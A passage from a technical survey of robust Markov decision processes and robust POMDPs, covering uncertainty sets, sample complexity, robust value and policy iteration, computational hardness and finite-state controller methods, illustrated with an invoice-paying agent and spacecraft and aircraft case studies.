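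A designer can also tune the radius by computing a policy for each of several radii, running each policy on models not used to build the set, and keeping the radius that works best. Suilen and colleagues describe related methods that treat models as samples from an unknown distribution, such as the weather conditions a drone might meet, and derive a guarantee for the next sample. If a finished policy performs acceptably on all 300 of 300 fresh models, the designer can be 95% confident that it will do so on at least 99% of models from the same source. This guarantee no longer covers the worst case, and the policy could fail disastrously on the remaining 1%. The 300 models must also be different from those used to choose the radius, or the test will overstate how well the policy performs.

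### What robust learning costs in data

So far the radius has represented sampling error, so it shrinks as data accumulate. Much of the theory on learning robust policies instead fixes the radius to cover differences between the system that supplied the data and the one where the policy will run. More samples then improve the estimate of the set's centre but don't change its size.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many samples a learner needs to get within ε of the best robust value. They assumed a simulator of the nominal model that returns independent samples for any state and action. With S states, A actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and discount factor γ, ordinary learning needs on the order of SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a ball in total variation distance, which is half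 the L1 distance, they proved that robust learning needs

SA / ( (1−γ)² · max{1−γ, σ} · ε² )

where σ is the radius. This is never more than ordinary learning needs. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1 it is ten times less. The saving arises because nature can send the agent to the worst state with probability σ from anywhere, which makes all states more alike in value. The gap between the best and worst state is at most about 10 in this example, compared with 100 in ordinary learning, so errors in the estimated probabilities matter less.

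With χ² balls, robust learning can instead need more samples than ordinary learning. Shi and colleagues showed that at a radius of about 1 it needs more by a factor of 1/(1−γ), or 100 times as many at γ = 0.99. This may be because the worst case magnifies errors in estimating the probability of a rare event. In a χ² ball of radius 1, that probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.11, but from 0.02 to 0.16, so an error of one percentage point in the estimate becomes an error of five points in the worst case.

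Early sample-complexity bounds for KL balls contained a factor of exp(1/(1−γ)), which is a 44-digit number at γ = 0.99. Later work replaced it with 1/p, where p is the smallest non-zero transition probability in the nominal model. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tightened the upper bound further and gave lower bounds for every radius. When the radius is below both (1−γ)² and p, robust learning has the same sample complexity as ordinary learning. When it is at least ln(1/p), the uncertainty set includes a model that sends the agent to the worst possible next state with certainty. The learner then only has to discover which outcomes can happen, which takes on the order of SA/p samples whatever the value of ε. For radii in between, the upper and lower bounds still differ in places.

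Most designers have logs instead of a simulator. Shi and colleagues extended their results to fixed datasets by replacing SA with 1/μ, where μ is the share of the data that comes from the rarest state-action pair. If one action makes up 0.1% of the log, this factor is at least 1,000. *ORVIT* (2025) covers agents that learn by acting in the real system. Its sample count for χ² balls grows in proportion to the radius, consistent with the simulator results. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) determines how many samples are needed for total variation balls when the goal is long-run average reward, but only with a simulator.

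None of these results helps in choosing the radius σ. With a large σ, a robust policy for a total variation ball may be easy to learn, but it can end up escalating everything.

### Opponents who adapt after the audit

The limit of 0.37 assumes that the 50 audited frauds are independent draws from the same source as future ones. If one gang sent all 50, they provide far less information than 50 independent draws would. If fraudsters later get the checking tool and rework each invoice until it passes, the true rate could approach 1, and the limit would no longer apply.

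A larger audit makes this mistake worse. With 1,000 passes in 5,000 frauds, Hoeffding's limit falls to 0.22, and the agent pays with more confidence based on evidence about fraudsters who have since changed their methods. Past frequencies can't limit what an opponent does next, so the range has to come from what the opponent can do: whether they can submit test invoices, how many they can afford, and whether they can alter the tool's reports directly. If the opponent could get more than 59% of frauds past the tool, the agent should not pay based on the tool's report alone, however good the tool's record.

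## Computing a robust policy when the state is visible

Given an uncertainty set, computing a robust policy means changing one step of the Bellman equation. The robust equation averages over next states using the worst probabilities in the set, rather than known ones. This adds little computation for rectangular sets, but for other sets, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be intractable.

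### The robust Bellman equation

Take an (s,a)-rectangular set, where nature chooses separately for each state-action pair, and write U(s, a) for the distributions it may choose from after action a in state s. The robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = maxₐ min { Σₛ′ P(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ] : P in U(s, a) }

(s,a)-rectangular problems always have an optimal policy that doesn't randomize. When an agent randomizes over its actions in state s, nature minimizes the average of the actions' values, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. Nature's choice after one action doesn't restrict its choice after another, so it can minimize each action's value separately. The agent's worst case is then a weighted average of the actions' worst-case values. This average can't exceed the largest of those values, so the agent loses nothing by always taking the action with the best worst case.

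The equation has exactly one solution because its right-hand side is a contraction. Each substitution multiplies the largest gap between two guesses by at most γ, as in an ordinary MDP. Nature's choice doesn't change this bound, because if the value of each option changes by at most some amount, so does the lowest value. Repeated substitution therefore converges as fast as in an ordinary MDP.

Grand-Clément points out that this argument doesn't use rectangularity. A robust Bellman equation has a unique solution even when nature's choices in different states depend on each other, but the solution may no longer be the robust value. The equation uses the worst case for each state separately, and the set may contain no single model that combines them all. The solution is then only a lower bound on what the agent can guarantee. In the earlier example of the tool with an unknown threshold, this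 kind of calculation gave −1.08 when the true worst case was about 0.7.

### Finding the worst distribution

The minimization over U(s, a) is known as the inner problem. An algorithm has to solve it many times, so its cost largely decides whether robust planning is practical. Suppose an action can lead to three next states, worth 0, 5 and 10 once the immediate reward and the discount are included:

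| | State worth 0 | State worth 5 | State worth 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal probabilities | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Permitted intervals | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 | |
| Worst case within the intervals | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| Worst case within an L1 ball of radius 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.5 |

Suilen and colleagues give a sorting algorithm for each kind of set. For intervals, the algorithm sorts the next states from worst to best and gives each its lower limit. It then adds the remaining probability to the worst state until that state reaches its upper limit, then to the next worst, and so on until none is left. In this example, the lower limits add up to 0.6, and the worst state can take the remaining 0.4. If its upper limit were 0.3, it would take only 0.2, the middle state would take the other 0.2, and the mean would be 5.0. No other distribution within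 the limits gives a lower mean, because moving probability from a worse state to a better one would raise the mean.

For an L1 ball, nature adds probability equal to half the radius to the worst state and takes the same amount from the best state, then from the next best if the best runs out. With a radius of 1.2, it moves 0.6 to the worst state, taking 0.5 from the best and 0.1 from the middle, which lowers the mean to 1.0.

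When the radius is small enough, the worst case can also be computed with a formula. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier results in which the loss from nature's choice equals the radius times a measure of the spread in the next states' values. For an L1 ball, this measure is half the gap between the best and worst values, so the worst case is 6.5 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.5, as before. For an L2 ball, which limits the square root of the summed squared errors, the measure is the square root of the summed squared deviations of the values from their plain average. This is 7.07 here, so a radius of 0.2 lowers the mean to about 5.09. Robust planning with these sets therefore amounts to ordinary planning with a penalty on actions whose outcomes vary widely in value. The formula ignores the rule that probabilities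 can't be negative, so it fails for large balls. At an L1 radius of 1.2, it gives 0.5 instead of the correct 1.0.

Sorting the states in the opposite order gives the best case, which is 8.0 for the intervals and 8.5 for the L1 ball. A designer can compute both extremes to see how much the uncertainty matters. Suilen and colleagues note that learning algorithms use the optimistic version to decide what to explore. Solving the inner problem for other convex sets generally requires a numerical optimizer.

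### Value iteration and policy iteration

Robust value iteration starts from any guess V₀ and repeatedly updates it by substituting the current guess into the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation. Each round solves one inner problem for each state-action pair. The worst-case distribution can change between rounds because the ranking of the next states depends on the current guess.

Grand-Clément's rule is to stop when a round changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ). The guess is then within ε of the robust value in every state, and the policy that picks the maximizing actions is within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of optimal. At γ = 0.9, stopping when the largest change is 0.001 gives values accurate to 0.01, but only guarantees a policy within 0.18 of the best. The policy guarantee is weaker because a small error in V can lead to a slightly worse action at every step, and these losses add up.

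Robust policy iteration starts from a policy and alternates between two steps:

1. Evaluate the policy against its worst case. With the policy fixed, nature's problem is an ordinary MDP, so any MDP algorithm will do.
2. Improve the policy by choosing, in each state, the action with the best worst case under the values just computed.

The algorithm stops when the second step leaves the policy unchanged. In an (s,a)-rectangular problem it must eventually stop, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and no round makes the policy worse.

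The two surveys differ on which method is faster. Grand-Clément expects policy iteration to take much more computation, since every round includes solving a whole MDP for nature. Suilen and colleagues report that policy iteration seems to be the preferred method because it solves fewer inner problems. The number of actions helps explain the difference. Value iteration solves an inner problem for every action in every state, whereas evaluating a fixed policy requires only the action that the policy takes. With 20 actions per state, 20 sweeps of evaluation take about as much computation as one round of value iteration. Policy iteration should therefore do best when there are many actions and the inner problem is slow to solve. When the inner problem can be solved by sorting a few next states, value iteration is simpler and probably fast enough. Suilen and colleagues knew of no extensive experiment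 that showed which method is faster.

Linear programming, a third standard method for ordinary MDPs, is hard to extend to robust ones. In an ordinary MDP, one can find V by minimizing the sum of its values, subject to the linear constraints that V(s) is at least the value of each action. In the robust problem, V(s) only has to be at least the lowest of several linear functions, so the feasible region may not be convex. Grand-Clément constructs an exact linear program for (s,a)-rectangular sets with flat sides, but it needs a block of variables for every deterministic policy. With 20 states and three actions, that is about 3.5 billion blocks.

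### Whether to keep calling a tool that fails

Suppose a person has confirmed that an invoice is genuine, so the invoice agent only has to pay it. Payment is worth 10, but the payment service sometimes fails. Each call costs 1, and the agent can see whether it succeeded. A slower payment route never fails and is worth 8.5 after its fee. There is no discounting.

If a call succeeds with probability p, the value of calling until one succeeds satisfies V = −1 + 10p + (1 − p)V. The solution is V = 10 − 1/p, since the agent makes 1/p calls on average. At p = 0.8, V is 8.75, so the agent should keep calling. If p could be as low as 0.6, the worst-case value is 8.33, so the agent should use the slow route.

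Robust value iteration reaches the same answer in two rounds. Success is always worth more than another attempt, so the worst case is p = 0.6 in every round. Starting from V₀ = 0, calling is worth −1 + 6 + 0 = 5 in the first round, less than the slow route's 8.5, so V₁ = 8.5. In the second round, calling once and then taking the slow route if the call fails is worth −1 + 6 + 0.4 × 8.5 = 8.4, which is still below 8.5, so the value stops changing. At p = 0.8, the second round gives 8.7, and later rounds approach 8.75.

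Calling is worthwhile only when p exceeds 2/3. The robust policy gives up 0.25 per invoice if p is 0.8 to avoid losing 0.17 if p is 0.6, which isn't obviously a good trade. A designer who maximized the average over these two values of p, and had to choose between always calling and always using the slow route, would always call unless the probability of the lower value exceeded 0.6.

Without discounting, the contraction argument no longer guarantees convergence. Value iteration works here because every call has at least a 60% chance of ending the task. If p could be zero, perhaps because the agent's credentials had expired, a policy of calling until success could run forever and build up an unlimited penalty. The common assumption that every model allows the same transitions would exclude this case from the analysis, but credentials could still expire in practice. Discounting would make the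 total penalty finite, only 10 for an endless run of failures at γ = 0.9, but the policy could still run forever. Limiting the number of calls is safer. An agent that switches to the slow route after three failures still earns 5.5 when every call fails.

### Policy classes and complexity

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) worked out how the shape of the uncertainty set affects the kind of policy that the agent needs and the difficulty of evaluating a policy. Suilen and colleagues summarize their results for discounted rewards when nature commits to one model:

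| Uncertainty set | Rectangularity | Policies sufficient for optimality | Evaluating a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | (s,a)-rectangular | Stationary, deterministic | Polynomial |
| Convex | s-rectangular | Stationary, randomized | Polynomial |
| Convex | Non-rectangular | History-dependent, randomized | NP-hard |
| Non-convex | (s,a)-rectangular | Stationary, deterministic | NP-hard |
| Non-convex | s-rectangular | History-dependent, randomized | NP-hard |
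| Non-convex | Non-rectangular | History-dependent, randomized | NP-hard |

A set is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members. "Polynomial" means that the computing time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. "NP-hard" describes the hardest problems in a class. Many non-convex sets are easy to handle; for example, if U(s, a) is a list of five candidate distributions, the inner problem only requires comparing five averages. The problem becomes difficult when the set's shape is too complicated for an algorithm to search efficiently.

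Adding all mixtures of its distributions to a rectangular set doesn't change a stationary policy's worst case, because nature minimizes an average, and a mixture of two distributions never gives a lower average than the worse of the two. But the optimal policy can change. In the earlier fork example, memory stopped helping once nature could mix the two models.

### Why the agent may need to randomize

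In an s-rectangular problem, one choice by nature can affect several actions in a state, so the agent may have to randomize, as shown in the section on specifying uncertainty. In an example from Grand-Clément, the agent keeps trying to finish a job, choosing between two actions at each attempt. The first action succeeds with probability p, for a reward of 1, and the second succeeds with probability 1 − p, for a reward of 2. A failed attempt gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.5, and nature can choose any p from 0 to 1.

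An agent that always takes the same action earns nothing, because nature sets p to 0 against the first action and to 1 against the second. If the agent takes the first action with probability x, its value is 4(1 − x)/(2 − x) when p = 0 and 2x/(1 + x) when p = 1. An intermediate p never gives the agent less than the lower of these two values, so the best x makes them equal. This x is √3 − 1, or about 0.732, and it guarantees the agent about 0.845.

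If the set were (s,a)-rectangular, nature could make both actions fail at once, and the robust value would be zero whatever the agent did. For s-rectangular sets, the robust Bellman equation has the agent choose a probability for each action before nature responds:

V(s) = max over π(s) of min { Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ] : P in U(s) }

Here π(s) stands for the agent's action probabilities in state s, and U(s) for nature's options there. Value iteration and policy iteration still work when U(s) is convex, but every update requires solving a small game in each state. Suilen and colleagues cite fast methods for several shapes of U(s), including L1 balls. Even simple problems can have optimal policies with irrational probabilities, such as √3 − 1. This matters little in practice, because these algorithms compute approximations.

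The agent rarely has to randomize over many actions. Grand-Clément proves that in each state it needs at most one more action than the number of independent quantities nature controls there. For example, if the failure rates of ten tools all depend linearly on a single load level, the agent never has to randomize over more than two tools.

### Why shared constraints make the worst case hard to find

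When constraints couple different states, finding the worst case can be NP-hard even if the agent has no decisions to make. Grand-Clément shows this with a proof adapted from Goh and coauthors. In the proof, the states form a network of one-way links, and nature may send the process only along these links. The agent earns 1 each time the process is in the starting state and 0 otherwise, so the worst case keeps the process away from that state for as long as possible.

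The set becomes non-rectangular when we also require that, for each state, the probabilities of moving there from all the states add up to one. The process then returns to the start after at most n steps on average, where n is the number of states. Because of discounting, an early return helps the agent more than an equally late one hurts it, so the worst case for the agent is that every return takes exactly n steps. This would reduce the value to 1/(1 − γⁿ), or about 2.44 for five states and γ = 0.9. The value can fall this low only if the network contains a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every state once and then returns to the start. An algorithm that computed the robust value could therefore determine whether such a cycle exists, which is an NP-hard problem.

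The constraint on arrivals links nature's choices across states, so nature must plan the whole route at once. Without it, nature could choose separately in each state, and value iteration would easily find the worst case.

This result doesn't apply to every non-rectangular set. A designer with a list of ten complete models can find a stationary policy's worst case by evaluating it under each model and taking the lowest value. Finding the best policy is harder because that policy may need memory.

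### How far rectangularity can be relaxed

Grand-Clément and colleagues looked for the most general uncertainty sets that still work with dynamic programming. A set qualifies if one model in it solves nature's minimization problems in every state simultaneously. Only s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets qualify for all possible rewards (see the section on specifying uncertainty). If rewards don't depend on the next state, the shared-factor sets described there also qualify, as do several previously unstudied sets. These new sets have rectangular equivalents, both for evaluating policies and for finding the best one, so they are no less pessimistic than rectangular sets. Grand-Clément and colleagues also prove that whenever dynamic programming can evaluate every stationary policy, it can find the best one too, which means most of the difficulty lies in computing the worst case.

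Kumar and colleagues study a set that fails this test. They put one Lp ball around the entire table of transition probabilities, instead of a separate ball for each state-action pair, so that a single bound limits all the errors together. With 100 state-action pairs and a shared L2 radius of 0.1, the set allows an error of 0.1 at one pair or errors of 0.01 at all 100. A rectangular set with a radius of 0.1 at every pair would allow errors of 0.1 everywhere at once. They argue that most of a rectangular set's volume consists of combinations with large errors everywhere, which are very unlikely when errors are spread over many pairs. This argument is reasonable for independent sampling errors, but it doesn't apply to a shared outage, which could cause large errors at many pairs at once.

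They divide the problem into two parts. Nature first splits the budget among the state-action pairs, which creates an ordinary (s,a)-rectangular set, and then finds the worst model in that set. The worst model has a simple form, in which every pair's probabilities shift in the same direction but by different amounts. With 100 states and five actions, nature therefore has to choose 600 numbers instead of 50,000: 500 sizes and one direction with 100 entries. The robust value of a policy is

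J − γ · max over b, k of (k · v)(d · b) / (1 + γ k · w)

Here J is the policy's value under the nominal model and v is the corresponding value function. The vector b contains the error sizes, and k is the direction of the shift. The product d · b sums the errors, weighted by how often the policy uses each pair, with later uses discounted. The numerator is large when nature concentrates its errors on frequently used pairs and moves probability from good states to bad ones. The vector w is what the value function would be if the errors in b were the rewards, and w reduces the penalty when the shift steers the agent away from the pairs with errors.

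Kumar and colleagues note that the general hardness proof relies on sets with many separate linear constraints, which a single Lp ball doesn't have. They describe their sets as "potentially tractable" and report that their evaluation algorithm did much better than brute force. But the problem isn't shown to be easy just because the hardness proof doesn't apply, and the maximum in the formula is itself difficult to compute. Their analysis also assumes a radius small enough that every table in the ball contains valid probabilities. Most planning models contain many transition probabilities of zero. Taken literally, the assumption excludes any nominal model with even one such zero, because a tiny error could make that probability negative.

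After evaluating a policy, a designer still has to improve it. Without a Bellman equation, the designer can use policy gradients, which adjust the action probabilities in small steps against the current worst model. Kumar and colleagues cite a result that this works for general uncertainty sets and reaches an accuracy of ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴. Making the answer ten times more accurate could therefore take 10,000 times as many steps, and each step requires finding the worst model again.

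### Available software

Ready-made software mostly covers interval sets. In 2024, Suilen and colleagues listed the probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm, which compute quantities such as the probability of reaching a goal or the expected cost of getting there. Both had basic support for interval MDPs. PRISM made it somewhat easier to write such models, while Storm had better support for models whose probabilities are formulas with shared parameters. The Julia package IntervalMDP.jl also handles intervals. Suilen and colleagues called for these tools to add L1 balls, more kinds of objective and possibly s-rectangular sets.

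Many model checkers work with costs that accumulate until the process reaches a goal, and the payment example fits this format. The payment is worth 10 on either route, so the agent only needs to minimize cost. The slow route costs 1.5. Calling until success costs 1.25 on average at p = 0.8 and 1.67 at p = 0.6. If the designer enters the success probability as an interval from 0.6 to 0.9, the model checker can compute the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, which is to take the slow route.

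A designer who has an L1 ball can give the tool the narrowest intervals that contain it. In the example with three next states, the worst case is still 4.5. With many next states, the intervals can be far looser than the ball, as in the earlier comparison with ten next states. The sorting algorithm for L1 balls takes only a few lines of code, so writing robust value iteration by hand is usually better than using intervals this loose.

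## Computing a robust policy when the state is hidden

When the agent sees the state, a designer can make the Bellman equation robust by replacing the known probabilities with the worst permitted ones. A hidden state complicates this, because the agent plans with a belief that it computes from the uncertain probabilities using Bayes' rule. The same history can therefore lead to a different belief under each model in the uncertainty set.

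### One report, many beliefs

Suppose the designer of the invoice agent knows only that the checking tool passes between 20% and 60% of frauds. After a "genuine" report, the probability that the invoice is genuine is 0.913 if the rate is 0.2, but 0.778 if it is 0.6. Paying makes sense only above 0.78, so the best action depends on the rate. In the worst case, a rate of 0.6, paying after a "genuine" report is worth −1.11, and following the tool's reports earns −1.09 per invoice. Escalating every invoice earns −1, so the robust policy escalates. If the designer could lower the upper limit on the rate to 0.59, the robust policy would follow the tool's reports instead.

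Updating with Bayes' rule and taking the most pessimistic belief after each report can make the agent too pessimistic if the tool's pass rate is fixed, because the worst-case rate depends on the report. After "genuine", the lowest belief comes from a rate of 0.6, but after "fraudulent" it comes from a rate of 0.2, which gives 0.226 compared with 0.368 at 0.6. Suppose the agent calls the tool three times on one invoice, the calls err independently, and it gets two "genuine" reports followed by a "fraudulent" one. No single rate in the range gives a final belief below 0.57. Taking the most pessimistic belief at every step gives 0.40, which is correct only if the pass rate can change between calls.

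Instead of looking for the right belief, the designer can pick a whole policy and compute what it earns under each model. Suppose the agent may call the tool twice and pays only if both reports are "genuine". With independent errors, this policy earns 4.77 per invoice at a rate of 0.2 and 1.03 at 0.6. Its robust value is 1.03, so the tool is useful again. (If the tool repeats its mistakes on the same invoice, the second call adds nothing.)

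The policy needs memory because the agent pays after the second "genuine" report, not the first. Two memory nodes are enough, one for "no report yet" and one for "one genuine report so far". A policy with a fixed number of memory nodes and a rule for moving between them is called a finite-state controller. Several of the methods below search for such controllers directly, without computing a belief for the agent to act on.

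### What nature sees and when it commits

*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) treats a robust POMDP as a game between the agent and nature, in which the designer must state rules that earlier papers often left implicit.

One rule concerns nature's information. Some observations reach both players, some only the agent and some only nature. Nature also sees the agent's past actions and remembers its own choices, whereas the agent never directly sees what nature chose. For a miscalibrated tool, the designer might give nature no private observations. For a fraudster, nature should know which invoices are fraudulent. (An attacker who rewrites individual reports needs a different model, which the next section covers.)

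The order of play (whether nature sees the agent's current action before choosing) still matters when the state is hidden. In an example from Bovy and colleagues, the agent can guarantee 150 if nature chooses first, but only 30 if nature sees the action.

The designer also has to specify when nature's choices become permanent, which Bovy and colleagues call "stickiness". Under full stickiness, or static uncertainty, nature commits at the start, and under zero stickiness, or dynamic uncertainty, it never commits. Their example is a delivery drone. Nature should commit if a dented blade causes an unknown but constant drift, but should stay free if the uncertainty comes from changing wind. An intermediate case is a town that tries out several positions for the monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones before settling on one. Nature can vary the chance of detection until the positions are final,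 and must then keep it fixed. A vendor that experiments with a checking tool's threshold before fixing it would fit the same pattern.

### Why static and dynamic values differ

Iyengar showed that static and dynamic uncertainty give the same robust value when the state is visible and the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular. Bovy and colleagues use a small counterexample to prove that the two values can differ when the state is hidden.

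The agent first receives one of two signals, each with probability 0.5. After signal 1, the hidden state is X with probability 0.9 and otherwise Y. After signal 2, it is always Y. From X, the process moves with probability p to a state where action a earns 200, and otherwise to one where action b earns 100. From Y, it moves with probability q to a state where b earns 200, and otherwise to one where a earns 100. The wrong action earns nothing, and the agent must choose between a and b knowing only the signal. Nature picks p and q independently, and q can be as low as 0.1.

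| | Nature commits | Nature may choose again |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's probability of a after signal 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent's probability of a after signal 2 | 0.7 | 2/3 |
| q after signal 1 | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| q after signal 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Robust value | 66.67 | 65.5 |

After signal 1, the agent mostly plays action b because X is the likelier state. A low q hurts it if the state is actually Y, so a nature that never commits sets q to 0.1 after signal 1 and returns it to 1/3 after signal 2. A committed nature must use the same q for both signals. The agent exploits this by playing action a slightly more often after signal 2, so that a low q helps it there exactly as much as it hurts it after signal 1.

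If the agent could see Y, the earlier signal would give it no reason to act differently there, and nature would have no reason to vary q. Iyengar's result relies on this. An agent that can't see the state usually needs its history, and a dynamic nature can tailor its choices to that history.

The gap in this example is under 2%. The invoice example with one or two calls has no gap, because a higher pass rate for frauds hurts the agent's best policy after every history. A gap can arise when the same unknown probability hurts the agent after one history and helps it after another, so a designer can check for such conflicts before considering which kind of uncertainty to assume.

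### When an optimal robust policy exists

Bovy and colleagues prove that every finite-horizon robust POMDP in their framework has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither the agent nor nature gains by deviating. The best return the agent can guarantee then equals the lowest return nature can hold it to, and an optimal robust policy exists. Whether this also holds for discounted returns over an infinite horizon is an open problem. A designer can often avoid the problem by using a finite horizon, because at γ = 0.9, everything after step 100 accounts for less than 0.003% of the largest possible return.

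Their proof translates the robust POMDP into a partially observable stochastic game that must track the values nature has already fixed. If nature never commits, there is nothing to track and the game has finitely many states. If nature commits at the start, the game has a separate branch for each of nature's infinitely many choices.

Even when an equilibrium exists, a policy that is optimal against the worst model may not be robust. In the example with two signals, the worst committed choice is p = q = 1/3, and every policy earns exactly 66.67 against it. One of these optimal policies plays a after signal 1 and b after signal 2, but it earns only 44.5 if q is 0.1 instead of 1/3. The robust policy must also ensure that nature cannot lower the designer's payoff by choosing a different model, which is why it randomizes.

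### Turning uncertain observations into uncertain transitions

Many algorithms allow uncertainty only in the transitions and require each state to produce a fixed observation. Bovy and colleagues show that these restrictions lose no generality. The designer adds the latest observation z to the state s, so each new state is a pair (s, z), and the agent sees only z. The probability of moving to (s′, z′) is the probability that the original system moves to s′ and produces z′. Rewards still depend only on s and the action.

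In the invoice example, the pairs consist of an invoice type and a report. If q is the rate at which the tool passes frauds, the four starting probabilities are:

| | Tool returns "genuine" | Tool returns "fraudulent" |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Fraudulent invoice | 0.3q | 0.3(1 − q) |

With q between 0.2 and 0.6, the two entries in the lower row become the intervals 0.06 to 0.18 and 0.12 to 0.24. The upper row is fixed, so the lower row must add up to 0.3, and every choice available to nature corresponds to a single value of q.

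This protection disappears if the pass rate for genuine invoices is also uncertain, say between 0.7 and 0.95. All four entries are then intervals, and nature can choose values within them that raise the share of frauds from 0.3 to 0.42, even though the designer knows that share exactly. The designer can prevent this by modeling two steps. The first draws the type of invoice with known probabilities, and the second draws the report with uncertain ones.

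The rewriting also enlarges the model. With 1,000 states and 50 observations there can be 50,000 pairs, although many of them may be impossible.

### Value iteration over beliefs

Takayuki Osogami's *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (2015) extends value iteration to robust POMDPs. In outline, the recursion is

V(b) = maxₐ min { r(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(bₒ) : P in U }

where r(b, a) is the expected reward for action a under belief b, and bₒ is the next belief after observation o. For each belief and action, nature picks transition and observation probabilities from the set U. Its choice determines how likely each observation is and also which belief follows from it.

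Bovy and colleagues classify this method as one where nature sees the agent's action and never commits to a choice, because the minimum sits inside the recursion and nature can respond to each belief separately. The agent therefore updates its belief as if nature had made its worst choice. Later work by Nakao and coauthors assumes that the agent learns nature's earlier choices, which removes the ambiguity about which belief is correct. A designer could justify that assumption for a tool whose error rate becomes public after each batch, but rarely for an opponent.

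A method's stated assumptions may also differ from those its algorithm uses. Bovy and colleagues point out that Saghafian (2018) defines the problem with one fixed but unknown model, then solves it with an algorithm that lets nature choose the model again at every step. The resulting guarantee is valid for the fixed model but may be lower than necessary.

The main limit on robust dynamic programming over beliefs is problem size, because there are infinitely many beliefs and each update includes a search over nature's options. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as limited to small state spaces and reports that its extensions typically do not scale to models like those in the paper, which have up to about 13,500 states.

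### Finite-state controllers by convex optimization

Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*, avoid beliefs by fixing the controller's number of memory nodes in advance. They combine each state with each memory node into one larger model, in which a memoryless policy is equivalent to the original controller. Finding the best such policy is still NP-hard. Nature chooses each uncertain probability from an interval before the agent acts. Every transition must keep a positive probability in all permitted models, so if a tool might stop responding altogether, the probability of that event needs a positive lower bound.

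The designer wants the controller with the highest worst-case return. Written as an optimization problem, this requires infinitely many constraints, because the value of a state can't exceed what the agent gets under any of the permitted distributions. Duality replaces them with a finite number. Recall the earlier example of three next states worth 0, 5 and 10, with intervals of 0.1–0.5, 0.2–0.6 and 0.3–0.7, where the worst-case mean was 4.0. For any number λ, the following quantity is a lower bound on the mean:

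λ + Σ [ lower limit × (value − λ) for states worth more than λ ] − Σ [ upper limit × (λ − value) for states worth less ]

At λ = 8 the bound is 2.8, and at λ = 5 it is 5 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 4.0, which equals the worst case. The solver can therefore treat λ as one more variable instead of checking every distribution.

The remaining problem multiplies unknowns together, namely the probability of an action and the value of the state that follows. Cubuktepe and colleagues handle this by repeated approximation:

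1. Start with a policy that chooses uniformly among the actions, and compute its exact worst-case value.
2. Replace each product yz with a linear approximation around the current values ŷ and ẑ, namely ŷz + ẑy − ŷẑ.
3. Solve the resulting linear program, allowing only limited changes to the policy and the values. Penalty terms keep the program solvable when the approximated constraints conflict.
4. Compute the new policy's exact worst-case value. If it has improved, accept the policy and allow larger changes next time. Otherwise reject it and allow smaller ones.

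The limit on changes is there because the approximation is only good nearby. Moving from ŷ = 0.5 and ẑ = 10 to y = 0.6 and z = 12 gives a true product of 7.2 and an approximate one of 7.0, and the error is the product of the two changes. The procedure stops when the policy meets the designer's target or the permitted changes become tiny. It may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. But the check in step 4 is exact, so the approximation never inflates the reported worst-case value. (Measuring how much error a finished controller tolerates is a separate task, which a later section covers.)

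### Spacecraft and aircraft

Cubuktepe and colleagues tested the method on a spacecraft that follows one of 36 orbits and can switch to a nearby one to avoid other objects. The probabilities of switching successfully and of locating the objects correctly lay between 0.50 and 0.95. The four versions of the problem had 36,048 to 349,480 states once the memory nodes were included.

They also computed policies for nominal versions of these models and applied them to the uncertain ones. Every nominal policy failed to meet the objective, and the probability of a close encounter rose by up to 60 percentage points. Robust planning took roughly ten times as long. The intervals were very wide, so this experiment shows how badly a nominal policy can do when the designer knows little. The nominal policies would presumably have done better with narrower intervals.

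Memory also helped. A five-node controller switched orbit 4 times in the paper's example trajectory, compared with 17 times for a controller without memory, and its trajectories were half as long on average. In a variant that minimized fuel use, with intervals of 0.90 to 0.95, memory reduced it from 178 to 153 newton-seconds. The robust check had numerical problems on the two versions with a finer time resolution.

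The second case was an aircraft avoiding an intruder, with 476,009 states. The pilot responded with a probability between 0.70 and 0.90, and the intruder accelerated in a given direction with a probability in one of three ranges. The method found a locally optimal policy within minutes for each range. Cubuktepe and colleagues then tested the policy for the narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.6, against the widest, 0.2 to 0.8. Its worst-case probability of finishing safely was only 0.55. Unlike a nominal policy, it already allowed for some uncertainty, but the range it assumed was too narrow.

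It is less clear how much a better policy would have gained. The paper lists the worst-case probabilities for the three ranges, from widest to narrowest, as 0.997, 0.976 and 0.76. That order is probably reversed, because widening a range cannot raise the highest worst-case probability that a policy can achieve. If so, planning for the widest range raises the guaranteed probability from 0.55 to 0.76.

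An earlier convex method (Suilen, Jansen and coauthors, 2020) produces exponentially larger optimization problems and is limited to memoryless controllers. It ran out of memory on the full aircraft models and on every spacecraft model except the smallest, where it did slightly better than the newer method. On aircraft models cut down to 18,718 states, each method produced the better policy once.

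### Training against a pessimistic model

Galesloot and colleagues let a neural network work out what the controller should remember. Their algorithm alternates between finding a policy for one ordinary POMDP and finding a POMDP in the uncertainty set that is bad for that policy:

1. Start with a model near the middle of the intervals.
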